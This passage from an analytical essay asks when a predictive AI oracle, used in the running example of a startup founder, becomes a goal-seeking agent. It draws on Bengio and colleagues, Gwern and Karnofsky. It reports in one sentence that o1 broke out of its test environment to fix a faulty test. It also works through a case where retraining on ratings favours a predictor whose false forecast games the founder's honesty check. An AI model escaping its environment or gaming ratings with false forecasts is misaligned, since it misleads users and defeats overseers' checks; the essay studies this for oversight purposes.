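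If the program runs every month on a fresh map, then after a lost customer or a bad newspaper story it will find whichever announcement now does best and send that out. The founder has then built something that keeps pushing towards a goal when circumstances change, although every part of it except the oracle could be written in a few lines.

Bengio and colleagues accept this. Their scaffold may consult an untrusted agentic model and use the predictor to check its proposals, and they note that the whole system may then be agentic even though the predictor isn't. They aim to keep the agency in code that people can read and audit. Their safety argument covers only misalignment in the predictor, not deliberate misuse or the safety of agentic programs that people build around it, so the founder's line of code falls outside their guarantee.

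If a system is goal-seeking whenever some part of it chooses outputs for their effects, then the system Bengio and colleagues propose is goal-seeking even if no user automates anything, because its guardrail withholds answers predicted to cause harm. They acknowledge that the guardrail is sensitive to consequences, and defend it on the grounds that its designers wrote the safety rule explicitly. The guardrail is a weak agent because it can only release or withhold each answer, but the example shows that even cautious designers don't want to meet a standard that forbids every part of a system from choosing outputs for their effects.

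### Why people would write the line

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that economic pressure will push people from tool AIs to agent AIs. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system's decisions, no improvement to the program can make the system more than twice as fast. People also mostly want results rather than advice. A driver who asks for a route would usually rather reach her destination without driving.

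How much this matters depends on how often somebody has to choose. The founder publishes one forecast a month, so she can easily spend an afternoon on the map. An online shop might tell customers how likely each of 10,000 products is to sell out this week, knowing that the message affects sales. Spending ten seconds a day on each product's map would take one employee about 28 hours a day, so the shop will automate the choice or stop using maps.

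Keeping a person in the process may also achieve less than it seems to. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people played with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose the moves and used the computer to catch blunders, but later the players mostly picked from moves the computer suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Gwern also points out that drivers who follow Google Maps change the traffic it predicts, so in practice they become its "appendages". The word also fits a founder who publishes the top row every month without thinking.

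Gwern's other argument is that agents will be better informed than tools. An agent can decline to act when acting gains it nothing, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool, and where acting helps, it learns more. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a system that learns only from records of their decisions learns little about those mistakes. An oracle that could publish forecasts for many startups as experiments would soon find out which untested entries in the founder's map were wrong. People could get similar data by choosing announcements by lottery, without letting the oracle choose, though Gwern cites statistical results in which experiments that adapt to earlier findings yield information faster than fixed ones.

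*Tools want to become agents* argues that when a user asks an AI for the best plan within her resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. This suggestion can't appear in a map that contains only percentages. But if the founder let the oracle propose announcements in words, "our AI system will now handle investor relations" could rank highest, even if the oracle filled in every entry in that row honestly.

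Karnofsky considered the claim that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that a programmer who ignored ordinary caution to move faster would also ignore any theory of how to make agents safe, so the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His reply answers the argument as a criticism of GiveWell's advice, but the competitive pressure to build agents remains.

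Another worry is that training may produce an agent when developers wanted a tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its example is o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. Gwern came to take the problem more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could play the part of an agent.

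Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by changing the data. They would record most text as a statement somebody made, and have the predictor judge separately whether the statement is true. When a document expresses a wish to survive, the predictor learns that a person expressed the wish and has to explain why, instead of learning to continue the sentence. They give only requirements for this step, not a finished method.

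### Four questions

Whether a system with a response map is still a tool depends on its surroundings, so the founder has to examine more than the predictor. She can ask four questions.

A tool's objective should come from the user, and she should be able to state it. In Karnofsky's tool, she supplies P, the parameter to be maximized. If the oracle's developer has added a second aim, such as keeping customers subscribed, the user is partly serving the developer.

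**Does any training signal depend on what users choose or how those choices turn out?** The training rules of Bengio and colleagues forbid any such signal. Gwern's example of a service that adopted one is YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video a person would watch to reinforcement learning, in which the system learns from rewards for its recommendations.

If the predictor searches for the announcements to put on the list, its search method influences the founder before she sees a single number. A rule that includes every whole percentage avoids this because it leaves the predictor nothing to select.

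**Can the user inspect the choice and reject it?** She needs time to review it before the announcement goes out, enough understanding to judge it, and an acceptable alternative, which may be making no announcement. A shop or charity that makes many announcements can measure this by recording how often its staff reject the top suggestion. If they never do, their approval probably means little. The founder could occasionally include a row she knows is bad and see whether her colleague notices.

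### Three arrangements

The table applies the questions to three ways of using the same oracle.

| | Fixed grid, read by the founder | Ten statements, ranked by the predictor | Automatic chooser, retrained on user satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the objective? | The founder, after reading the map | The founder, in her request | The founder wrote one, and the ratings add another |
| Does training depend on choices or results? | No | No | Yes |
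| Who drew up the list? | A rule fixed in advance | The predictor | A rule fixed in advance |
| Can the user inspect and reject? | Yes, every row | Yes, but only the ten she sees | Only after publication |

The fixed grid meets all four criteria for a tool. The founder may still rely on a false entry, but nobody benefits from the error, and any goals involved are hers.

Karnofsky would call a predictor that ranks statements for the founder a tool, because his tool also works out which action would maximise P and then displays the best candidates. By the criterion about effects it is goal-seeking, because it picked its ten statements for what they would do to investors. Which description is more useful depends mainly on the size of the search. Ranking ten drafts that the founder wrote herself adds little danger, but searching a billion possible statements can turn up ones that work by means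 she would reject, and her right to refuse helps only if she can recognise them. The ranking may matter less than the search, since putting sponsored e-books first in a neutral list barely changed what people chose.

The automatic chooser would be an agent even without the retraining, but its goal would be written in one readable line. Retraining gives the predictor a goal too. Suppose the founder's program publishes the forecast with the highest chance of success among those for which the map puts the outcome within one point of the forecast. With an accurate map, it publishes 93 percent, and the real chance is about 92. Customers give the service five stars if their company succeeds and one if it fails, so the expected rating is 1 + 4 × 0.92, or about 4.7.

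Suppose another version of the predictor falsely reports that announcing 100 percent leads to a 99 percent chance. That row passes the one-point test and has the best reported outcome, so the program announces 100 percent. The real chance is 95 percent and the expected rating is 4.8. A developer who chooses between versions by their ratings will keep the one whose false forecast passes the founder's honesty rule. Accuracy records may not reveal the problem either. The expected squared error is 0.049 for the false entry and 0.072 for the honest entry for 93 percent, because an almost certain success is easier to predict. The developer would have to compare many forecasts of 99 percent with their results to find that about one company in twenty fails.

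The retraining is therefore more serious than the automation. If the founder deletes the line of code and goes back to reading the map herself, an honest predictor is a tool again, but one that has learned from ratings will still give her the false entry.

### The best reply on each side

Defenders of tools can object that the argument from FixDT would also make a road map dangerous, because a map and a driver together make up an agent. What matters is that the predictor has no goal of its own, so each user can add a goal, read it and change it. Even if somebody automates the choice, an agent whose goal is written in one line is much easier to correct than one whose goals are spread through a neural network's weights.

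They can also dispute how strong the pressure to build agents is. Developers may get most of a system's intelligence from training it to predict fixed data and add only a thin layer of agency. Gwern grants that agents are harder to build and may need more data and computation. He also notes Eric Drexler's 2019 argument that narrow tools would win out economically. A charity deciding on one appeal a year, for example, has little reason to pay for an agent.

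The other side can answer that the harm a short chooser can do depends on its loss function and its map. Unlike the driver's road map, a response map shows how to get other people to do what the user wants. As the map becomes more accurate and covers more kinds of announcement, the same line of code becomes a more capable agent, and it will exploit anything the founder left out of the loss. Her first loss function, which counted only the chance of failure, would already have led it to tell investors that success was certain.

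It is also not enough that she can read the line and delete it. Deleting it stops next month's forecast, but investors have already acted on this month's. If she wants the power to refuse, she has to be able to use it before publication, which takes her one afternoon for a monthly forecast.
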